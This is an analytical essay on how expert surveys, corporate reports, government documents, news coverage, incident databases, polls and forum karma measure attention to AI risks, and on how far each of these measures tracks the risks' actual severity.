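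Three of those five are also in the top five by severity. The largest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues highlight is overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people becoming dependent on AI systems or trusting them in a medical emergency. It ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity.

They offer two explanations. One is salience, meaning that people choosing among risks outside their own field may pick the ones they have heard most about. Only 111 experts claimed expertise in overreliance, so most of the people who could name it as a top concern had not rated its severity. Anyone who has used a chatbot can also easily picture emotional dependence on one.

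The other explanation is that the experts care about harms that the severity scale leaves out. This is quite plausible for overreliance, because the scale's ten kinds of harm include damage to property and to democratic norms, but not loneliness, dependence or lost skills. If this explanation is right, the concern ranking may be the better one for overreliance.

The form of the question could also produce some of the mismatch. Like Gallup's question about the most important problem, a top-three question makes respondents choose some items over others. A risk that every expert ranked fourth would get no votes.

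Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare the top-three choices of experts in overreliance with those of the other respondents. If salience is the main cause of the mismatch, the other respondents should have chosen overreliance more often. Until someone makes that comparison, the mismatch is suggestive evidence that even specialists respond to publicity when asked for a quick overall view.

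### What large companies acknowledge

Annual reports provide a different kind of attention metric because they show which risks companies thought worth mentioning to investors. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included the top 100 by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

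The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. A language model triaged 13,999 search results, and a human reviewer decided which documents to include. The researchers then searched the texts for 165 terms related to AI and its risks, and a language model judged whether each matching passage acknowledged any of the 24 risks. A passage counted as an acknowledgement if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if the company did not say what it was doing about it.

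To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk was somewhat higher between the model and the human coders (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) than among the coders themselves (0.43 to 0.72). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. A person also reviewed the final verdict for every company and risk.

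Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge a single AI risk. For the largest 1,000, Saeri and colleagues estimate the share at 62%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. Among the top 100, five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements:

- discrimination (41% of companies)
- weapons and cyberattacks (35%)
- fraud and scams (29%)
- loss of privacy (26%)
- devaluation of human creativity (25%), which includes AI-generated work disrupting creative industries.

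None of the 100 companies acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. The Delphi panel rated these three risks among the five most severe. More companies (16%) acknowledged false information.

Someone who used company reports to choose five risks to work on would therefore pick one of the experts' top five (weapons and cyberattacks). A random choice of five would do about as well, including 1.1 of them on average.

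### How much a correlation over 23 risks can show

Across the 23 risks compared, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). With the severity ratings for the scenario with mitigations, it was −0.26 (−0.65 to 0.20). Both correlations exclude AI welfare because the severity scale had no place for harm to AI systems and the experts interpreted the question in different ways.

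The intervals are wide because each risk is only one data point. For a correlation near zero, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√(n − 3), or 0.44 for n = 23 risks. Studying 2,000 companies instead of 200 would make the percentage for each risk more precise, but there would still be only 23 risks to correlate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require nearly 390 risks.

The result is strong evidence that companies don't mention risks in proportion to their severity, since a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 would be very hard to reconcile with the data. It doesn't rule out a weak positive correlation of 0.2, or a moderate negative one in which companies tend to avoid mentioning the worst risks. The top five mean severity ratings differ by only 0.05, so the ratings must contain a fair amount of noise, which makes a weak correlation even harder to detect.

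The comparison also depends on how the risks are categorized. A company that warns of criminals using AI to hack its systems counts as acknowledging weapons and cyberattacks but not dangerous capabilities, even though the second category includes the ability to hack. Saeri and colleagues say in the Delphi study that the two categories overlap in practice. If they were merged, at least 35% of the largest companies would count as acknowledging the merged risk, and one of the three apparent blind spots would disappear. The experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics, while a bank that mentions the subject probably means attacks on its own computers.

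### Companies notice their own exposure

However, companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it. The Delphi experts had also rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point was associated with a 7.4 percentage point higher chance that a company acknowledged the risk (95% interval 4.0 to 10.8). For example, 67% of companies in sectors extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged it, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable sectors.

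This estimate is more precise because it draws on 2,300 company-risk pairs, but the pairs are not fully independent. Information companies may also account for part of the effect. Experts rated their sector as vulnerable to many risks, and these companies acknowledged more AI risks overall, an average of 7.1 compared with 2.9 across the top 100. Even companies in extremely vulnerable sectors failed to acknowledge 77% of the risks they could have.

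The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI to be among those most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks, but this made no apparent difference to which risks the developers acknowledged. Of the 13 such developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

Saeri and colleagues think companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm everyone else. That would explain both results. A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool costs a company money, but power centralization might well make it richer, so its board seems unlikely to warn shareholders about that risk.

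Company disclosures are therefore a reasonable guide to which AI risks threaten which businesses. They are close to useless for finding risks that a business would impose on other people, including some that a charitable funder is likely to care about most.

### Disclosure is an imperfect sign of attention

A company can worry about a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage or because its lawyers advise against it. It can also mention a risk as a formality. Annual reports in the United States have to describe the main risks to the business, so a sentence about AI may reflect only legal caution. The researchers recorded only whether a company acknowledged a risk, so they counted a single sentence the same as a detailed discussion.

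The sample also leaves out the organisations most likely to discuss the severe risks. Several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, were not publicly traded, so they could not appear in a ranking by market value. The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual AI systems. The near absence of dangerous capabilities from the disclosures is therefore evidence about big listed companies' corporate documents, and much weaker evidence about the AI industry as a whole.

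The researchers may also have missed some documents, and others may have come out since. They collected most of the documents in January and February 2026. In June they invited companies to correct the record, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

### US federal documents give a different list

Governments might be expected to address any risks to the public that companies neglect. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed bills, executive orders and agency guidance. For each of the 24 risks, a language model classified each document as describing specific measures, only mentioning the risk, or not covering it. The table compares how often companies and federal documents covered eight of the risks.

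| Risk | 100 largest companies | 684 federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 13% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 2% |
| False information | 16% | 13% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15% | 49% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 37% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 3% |

The two lists are only loosely related. Their rank correlation is about 0.35 across the 21 risks with usable counts in both, which is compatible with zero for so few items. The comparison excludes AI welfare. It also excludes fraud and weapons because the published table of federal counts swaps their descriptions. A risk that gets little attention in one place may get plenty in another, so calling a risk "neglected" means little without specifying who neglects it.

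Only 21 federal documents mention power centralization, and only one of those describes detailed measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents seldom address risks involving values and the distribution of benefits because people find it hard to agree on them. By contrast, 251 documents mention competitive dynamics, though only 41 of them go into detail.

Some of these counts may be too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research programme behind the repository, warns that the language model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. That could inflate the count for governance failure in particular. The team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way.

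A count of documents is also a poor measure of how well a government protects people. The Delphi experts gave finance the highest possible median vulnerability rating on 17 of the 24 risks, while fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any broad type of risk mention the sector. But the collection excludes most general laws, many of which already apply to banks. Counting documents also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

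Franklin (2026), working outside the MIT group, reached a similar result for social and economic risks. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scored 21 governance instruments against a separate list of 29 risks, from 0 (unaddressed) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. One person did the scoring, but it does not depend on the MIT categories or on the same language model.

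### Whether publicity shapes the expert ranking too

All these comparisons treat the Delphi ranking as a benchmark of importance, but publicity may have shaped the experts' ratings as well.

There is some evidence for this in the top-three question and in the experts' written comments, which draw on current events. One expert supported a view about chatbots and toxic content by linking to a Reuters investigation of Meta's rules for its chatbots. This is good practice, because an investigation can reveal facts, but it becomes a problem if ten stories about the same facts move a rating further than one story would.

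A Delphi design counters some of the ways opinion spreads. Because answers are anonymous, a junior researcher does not have to defer to a famous professor. Written reasons share one person's specific knowledge with everyone else and expose misunderstandings about what a category covers. Someone who rated a risk highly because of a vague impression may lower the rating after reading a good counterargument.

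But the design can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each expert's rating contains an individual error of about 1 point and a shared error of about 0.5 points from reading the same headlines. Averaging the ratings of 100 experts shrinks the individual error to about 0.1 points but leaves the shared error at 0.5. The published interval would be narrow despite the shared error, because it reflects only the differences between experts. Showing experts the group's ratings may even strengthen a shared error, if some of them move towards the majority without new evidence.

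Limiting severity ratings to people with expertise is probably the study's better defence against the influence of headlines, because someone who has worked on AI fraud for five years has other evidence to draw on. However, people tend to choose fields they think are important, and working in a field keeps them thinking about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

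The objection's relevance to the company comparison depends on whom the publicity influenced. Headlines that swayed both experts and companies would have raised the correlation between their lists, so they can't explain why the lists don't match.

Experts' rankings could reflect publicity within their own field. If AI researchers rate power centralization highly because their colleagues often write about it, the benchmark could be wrong and the companies' silence more reasonable than it looks. The Delphi study does not rule this out. News rankings of AI risks can be used to test the general press's influence, but testing the field's own influence would require judges who know the subject and have little contact with these researchers, and such judges are hard to find.

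The experts also could not have rated a danger that nobody had yet written about, because Slattery and colleagues built the list of 24 risks from other people's published frameworks.

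## News coverage and public concern about AI risks

If headlines shaped the Delphi panel's ratings, the risks the experts rated most severe should also get the most coverage. Checking this requires counting what AI news covers. The count also matters because far more people read the news than vote on forums or trade on prediction markets.

### Which harms appear in the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made such a count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using English-language news published between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with over a million article URLs and narrowed them down in stages.

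| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search GDELT, a database of world news, for 41 AI keywords | 1,218,058 article addresses |
| Keep only national news outlets | 235,636 addresses |
| Keep only outlets with a usable rating of political leaning | 163,314 addresses |
| Download the text | 42,853 articles from 27 countries |
| Have a language model (GPT-4o) pick out articles that describe an effect of AI | 32,439 articles |
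| Have the model summarise every harm in them | 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles |

Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand. They started from an existing list of AI risks and added categories for harms that didn't fit. GPT-4o sorted the rest. The researchers kept the six of 12 broad categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the harms that the human coders put there. An article can count towards several categories.

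| Category | Examples | Share of articles that report a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election disinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse imagery, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% |

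Economic risks such as job losses appeared in a quarter of these articles, more than three times as many as existential risks.

The percentages leave out the 62% of downloaded articles that reported no harm. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853. Much of the remaining coverage of AI is favourable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In Denmark, 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies in 2025 were positive, according to the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026).

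### Language, paywalls and coding errors

The sample covers 27 countries, but American outlets supplied 43% of the downloaded articles, and the United States, India and Britain together supplied about two-thirds. China supplied 549 articles and Latin America none. English-language papers in Nigeria or Japan may also differ from papers in the languages most people there speak. These gaps matter because coverage varies a great deal between media systems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes an analysis that found risk almost entirely absent from Chinese state-aligned media.

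Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they wanted. The rest were behind paywalls or sign-up walls, or had disappeared. Nobody knows how the missing articles would change the order, but financial newspapers often charge for access, and they probably write more about markets and jobs than about hate speech.

The model's coding errors are easier to estimate, because the hand-sorted sample shows how often it was wrong. Of the harms it labelled existential, 75% really were (its precision), and it found 95% of those that existed (its recall). A rough correction multiplies the reported share by precision and divides by recall:

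7.2% × 0.75 / 0.95 = 5.7%

The same correction reduces societal risks to about 43% and content safety to 6.9%. The correction is rough because the researchers measured accuracy per harm, not per article. The six categories stay in the same order, but the hand-sorted sample contained only 38 existential harms and 37 content safety harms, so the order of those two is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that the ranking omits three categories of harm. The model found only 27% of the harms in the "structure and power" category, so the researchers dropped it. They also dropped technical failures and information risks, such as chatbots making things up. The hand-sorted sample still gives a rough idea of how common the dropped harms were. Structure and power made up 2% of all the harms in it, compared with 13% for economic risks and 4% for existential ones.

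### Differences between countries and parties

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers analysed 12,385 articles from six countries. This time they used the seven broad domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the model agreed with human coders much more closely. These are the shares of articles from each country that reported four kinds of risk:

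| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

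A funder who picked the risk with the most news coverage would choose socioeconomic harm in the United States and South Africa, and malicious use in the other four countries. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in risk. South Africa has extremely high unemployment, so a technology that replaces workers may well do more damage there. But a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would cross borders, so national differences in coverage of such risks can't all reflect differences in importance.

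Political leaning made a difference too. Among American outlets, those on the right reported malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and socioeconomic or environmental harm in only 25.7%. For outlets just right of centre, the second figure was 40.2%. (The right-wing sample is small, at roughly 460 articles.)

Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets, but the two groups mostly covered different issues, which a count of articles about "discrimination" adds together. Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and of an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

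The overall tone of a country's news can also distort comparisons of AI coverage between countries. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not really about AI. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so the gap in AI coverage largely reflects the more negative tone of North American news in general.

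North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone. This adjustment may remove too much, since an article about a dangerous chatbot is negative partly because the chatbot is dangerous. The comparison with other subjects doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence.

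All three datasets end in autumn 2024, and coverage has changed since then. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorted media reports of AI harms into 14 themes in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). It found that some themes were taking up a growing share of coverage, some were shrinking, and others came and went. A ranking from 2024 may therefore be out of date. The emphasis on the present seems to have lasted, though. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American daily newspapers, found that they stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

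### The news order against the experts' order

The six-country study and the Delphi panel used the same repository, but their results are harder to compare because the news study counted seven broad domains and the panel rated 24 specific risks. Two of the panel's five most severe risks, power centralization and competitive dynamics, belong to the socioeconomic and environmental domain. A third, weapons and cyberattacks, belongs to malicious use. These two domains get the most coverage, so coverage appears to match the panel's ratings well.

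The socioeconomic domain covers unemployment, inequality and the devaluation of creative work, as well as who ends up controlling powerful AI. In the first study's hand-sorted sample, economic harms were over six times as common as harms involving structure and power, so news coverage of the domain is probably mostly about jobs, with little about control of AI. A rank correlation across the seven domains would also be inconclusive, because its margin of error would be almost 1.

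A few narrower categories line up better:

- Environmental harm came last of the six categories in the news. It was also one of only five risks to which the panel gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.
- Power centralization was fourth on the panel's severity list, while structure and power made up about one in 50 of the hand-sorted harms from the news.
- Overreliance ranked 20th of 24 for severity. The domain that contains it, human-computer interaction, got the least coverage in the six-country study (9.3% of articles).

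The first two are large attention gaps, and the third shows agreement. All three are imprecise, because few experts rated environmental harm and the panel answered a year after the news data end. Still, the general press seems unlikely to have persuaded the experts to worry about power centralization, since it wrote so little about it.

Overreliance may be different. The panel ranked it much higher when asked for a quick view of what concerned them than in their careful answers. They gave the quick view in the autumn of 2025, just after a wave of stories about teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. The timing is consistent with publicity affecting the quick answers more than the careful ones, but doesn't prove it.

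Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with research. Malicious use was the second most common domain in the news and the third most common in the documents behind the MIT repository, where 71% of documents mention it. Misinformation was the least common domain in those documents but was more prominent in the news. How often researchers mention a risk is also an attention metric, so this comparison can't show whether news or research better reflects the importance of each risk.

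### What reporters find that experts miss

Allaham and colleagues argue that news should inform risk assessment for three main reasons, none of which depends on how popular a topic is. First, reporters don't work for the companies that build AI, whereas a company assessing its own products has an incentive to focus on the problems that are easiest to fix. Second, experts know the risks within their own professional experience and can overlook others. Third, some harms are visible only to the people they affect, and reporters can interview those people.

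Journalists helped to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They also investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. When Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms reported in the news, they had to add 16 categories missing from their starting list, including environmental damage, emotional harm and overreliance.

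That last result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the starting list came from government and company policies. Finding harms in the news that those policies left out is useful, but researchers already knew about at least some of them. The MIT repository, for example, covers environmental harm and overreliance.

Reporters are not entirely independent either. *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it.

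News coverage is much more useful for discovering harms than for ranking them, because further articles about the same case add little information about the size of the harm. A funder could sensibly use the news to find risks to consider and ignore how many articles each one gets.

### Incident counts are partly counts of coverage

The two best-known databases of AI incidents get most of their material from the news, so they may not avoid this problem, even though they appear to count harms directly. They are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,660 entries in early December 2026.

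The OECD's monitor is almost fully automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident (AI caused harm), a hazard (it plausibly could) or neither. Another model merges apparent duplicates.

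The monitor can count a warning alone as a hazard. On 5 December 2026 it added an entry because Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had said that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years. Another entry that day recorded a warning from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The day before, the monitor had listed the same fall in the price of bitcoin twice, under slightly different titles. These counts can't be used to check whether coverage of extinction matches the real danger, because they are themselves a measure of coverage.

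*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incident reports combines how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. Suppose that in one year chatbot use doubles, reporters become one and a half times as likely to cover an incident, and the share of uses that cause harm falls by a third. The count will double (2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2), even though each use has become safer.

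Their own case study shows how unstable the numbers can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one case, and 12 for 2025, which their method converted into between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite entries, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composite entries presumably account for nearly all of the total. The jump therefore reflects what a company chose to publish more than a change in how chatbots behaved.

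Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news removes some of the distortion. OECD (2026), a conference presentation by the monitor's team, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI news events was stable. This suggests that much of the rise comes from growth in AI news. The stable share doesn't rule out that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

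Four further biases affect which incidents get in:

- Surprising or controversial events are more likely to make the news in the first place, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).
- Incidents involving large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges.
- Public interest in AI increases reporting, while growing familiarity reduces it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that routine incidents may attract less coverage over time, so a harm could vanish from the record by becoming common.
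- Fashions in reporting carry over into the database. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) explains that deepfake scams featured heavily in its intake because they were prominent in the news.

The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't reliably measure how much attention it got. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that a single prolific volunteer often submits most of the articles about an incident. One such volunteer said they stopped searching when further articles added nothing new or time ran out.

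Incident databases are still useful as a lower bound. If a database lists six suicides linked to chatbots and the reports are accurate, there were at least six. The counts are much less useful for judging which harms are growing, and they provide almost no information about harms that have not happened yet.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of the focus on extinction worry more about how the warnings affect attention to other problems than about the number of articles. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed at length in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) names the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who have made similar arguments in the popular media.

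The argument is that attention, research money and legislators' time are limited, and that a story about the end of humanity takes up more than its share because it is more gripping than one about a biased hiring tool. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* says that this focus on extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. It adds that working on these problems would also reduce the long-term danger, because a flawed AI system attached to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent. Some critics also think that warnings of extinction benefit technology companies by drawing attention away from harms the companies are responsible for now.

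A milder version of the view comes from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they also take long-term risks seriously, but think extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

Research on competition between issues gives good support to the premise that attention is limited, but coverage of extinction risk might take attention from something unrelated, such as pensions policy, rather than from other AI risks. It might also increase attention to AI as a whole, if people who read a story about extinction go on to read one about facial recognition. Articles about existential risk were a small minority even in 2023 and 2024, which also weakens the critics' case. But article counts don't measure prominence, and a few front-page stories or a summit of world leaders could have a disproportionate influence.

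Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first (3,000 people) and third (4,800) were American, while half of those in the second (3,000) were British. One group saw five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

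Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
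| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people, the figures in the other three rows should be negative, but all except one are positive. Only three results remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests: both figures in the first row and the +0.18 in Study 1, which is evidence against distraction.

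The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for the critics, and it only just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. The p-value in Study 3 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as big as the one in Study 2. However, participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, so a small effect under some conditions remains possible.

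Hoes and Gilardi's results make it unlikely that reading about extinction leaves people much less worried about present harms. But the critics' main concern is scarce resources. Participants can rate every risk ten out of ten, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with one grant has to choose between them. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines in a single sitting, not years of coverage. Emma Hoes makes a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

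Testing the claim about newsrooms or budgets would take a different design. Researchers could look for times when extinction warnings suddenly filled the news for reasons unrelated to present harms, then check whether hearings, grants or articles on those harms declined. The study of disaster relief during the Olympics used a similar design.

In Study 3, participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but put their impact at about the same level. This is probably because a scale from 1 to 10 has too little room to show the difference, not because people think human extinction would be about as bad as biased algorithms and lost jobs. If someone gives the first harm an 8, they can rate the worst possible catastrophe only two points higher. Surveys of this kind will therefore tend to understate the importance of unlikely but enormous harms, whatever people believe.

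### Concern is not priority

People can worry about AI and still care more about other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% were also concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when people ranked problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

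The two results are compatible because the questions differ. People can say they are concerned about AI without deciding whether it matters more than war, but they have to decide when they rank the two. A funder can use the first kind of poll to judge whether the public would back a new law in principle. The second kind is better for predicting whether politicians will spend time on it.

Neither kind measures expected harm. A low rank may also hide some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing their job to it might answer "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues think something like this is happening, and that most people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure.

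They also argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, despite years of publicity. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Internet searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when stories about chatbots and suicide became prominent.

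To find out what might work better, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

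The test is reasonable evidence about which messages people prefer, but weaker evidence about what makes them act, because nobody had to sign a petition or call a politician. The method measures only relative appeal, so the last-placed theme could still persuade many people. The lack of a mass movement by 2025 doesn't show that the warnings failed, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Warnings may also take years to have an effect, as they did with global warming.

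*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample. It affected both public opinion and policy, although nobody had fully experienced the catastrophe it depicted. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact.

The paper is particularly relevant to funders because it treats extinction as a serious risk but recommends talking about jobs and children. It recommends this because these subjects move people, in the hope that the resulting pressure will produce laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. If campaigners follow this advice, public concern about jobs and children will grow for reasons unrelated to how harmful those risks are compared with others.

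The ranking of AI below other problems dates from June 2025, and such rankings can change within weeks, as they did in Sweden. It is therefore weak evidence of how much AI mattered to voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Votes can be a better test of priority than polls, because someone who chooses a candidate because of AI policy gives up the chance to choose based on taxes or health care. But a vote doesn't record the voter's reason. A candidate who promises to regulate AI may win over one voter who fears extinction, another who fears losing their job and a third who dislikes the other candidate.

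## Forum votes as a measure of a post's value

Votes on forum posts don't record why people voted as they did. But LessWrong and the EA Forum have both held retrospective reviews, in which members vote on which posts proved most valuable a year or more after publication, so readers can compare what people liked at the time with what they valued later.

### How a post gets its karma

Readers can give a post a normal vote or a strong vote, up or down. On LessWrong, the value of a vote depends on the voter's karma, according to the site's guide to voting by jimrandomh and others. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma, while the value of a strong vote varies much more.

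| Voter's own karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

A post can reach 100 karma with normal votes from 100 newcomers, normal votes from 50 experienced users, or strong votes from 12 people with 10,000 karma each.

The EA Forum has a similar system. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an established user reports that their normal vote adds 2 points and their strong vote adds 8. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a 2025 discussion on the forum, one participant thinks 8 points is too much when a newcomer's strong vote adds only 2. They argue that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another replies that the weighting helps keep moderation sustainable. Defenders of LessWrong's system also argue that without it, the new users who arrive when a post becomes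 popular would decide its score.

Weighting votes by karma makes a post's score less reliable as evidence of its value. *Revisiting the karma system* points out that the people with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed members, who are likely to share the group's beliefs. Giving their votes more points increases the influence of those beliefs on the score. Twelve strong votes from people who have read the same posts for years are much weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions.

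Karma is also a net total, so it doesn't show how much voters disagreed. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

Most votes are upvotes, so a post's total depends heavily on how many people vote. Suppose 2,000 people see each of two posts. The first is about the forum's design, and 10% of them vote on it, adding 1 point each on average, so it gets 200 karma. The second is about detecting engineered viruses. Only 2% feel able to judge it, but they think it is outstanding and add 3 points each, so it gets 120 karma.

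### The EA Forum team's criticism

In early 2023, two members of the team that runs the EA Forum argued that karma overrates subjects everyone can discuss. Some users care about forecasting, others about animal welfare or global health, but nearly all are interested in the effective altruism community itself, so posts about the community draw votes from all these groups. The ten posts with the most karma in 2022 were all about the community, even though community posts received less than a third of the forum's total karma.

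The team members relate this to bike-shedding, the tendency of committees to spend more time on a bicycle shed than on a nuclear power station because everyone understands sheds. In their example, an author writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a few appreciative comments, then quickly writes a post about the forum's font and gets far more karma because everyone has an opinion on fonts. If this keeps happening, the author may start to believe that fonts matter more to the community, and may even come to agree that they matter more.

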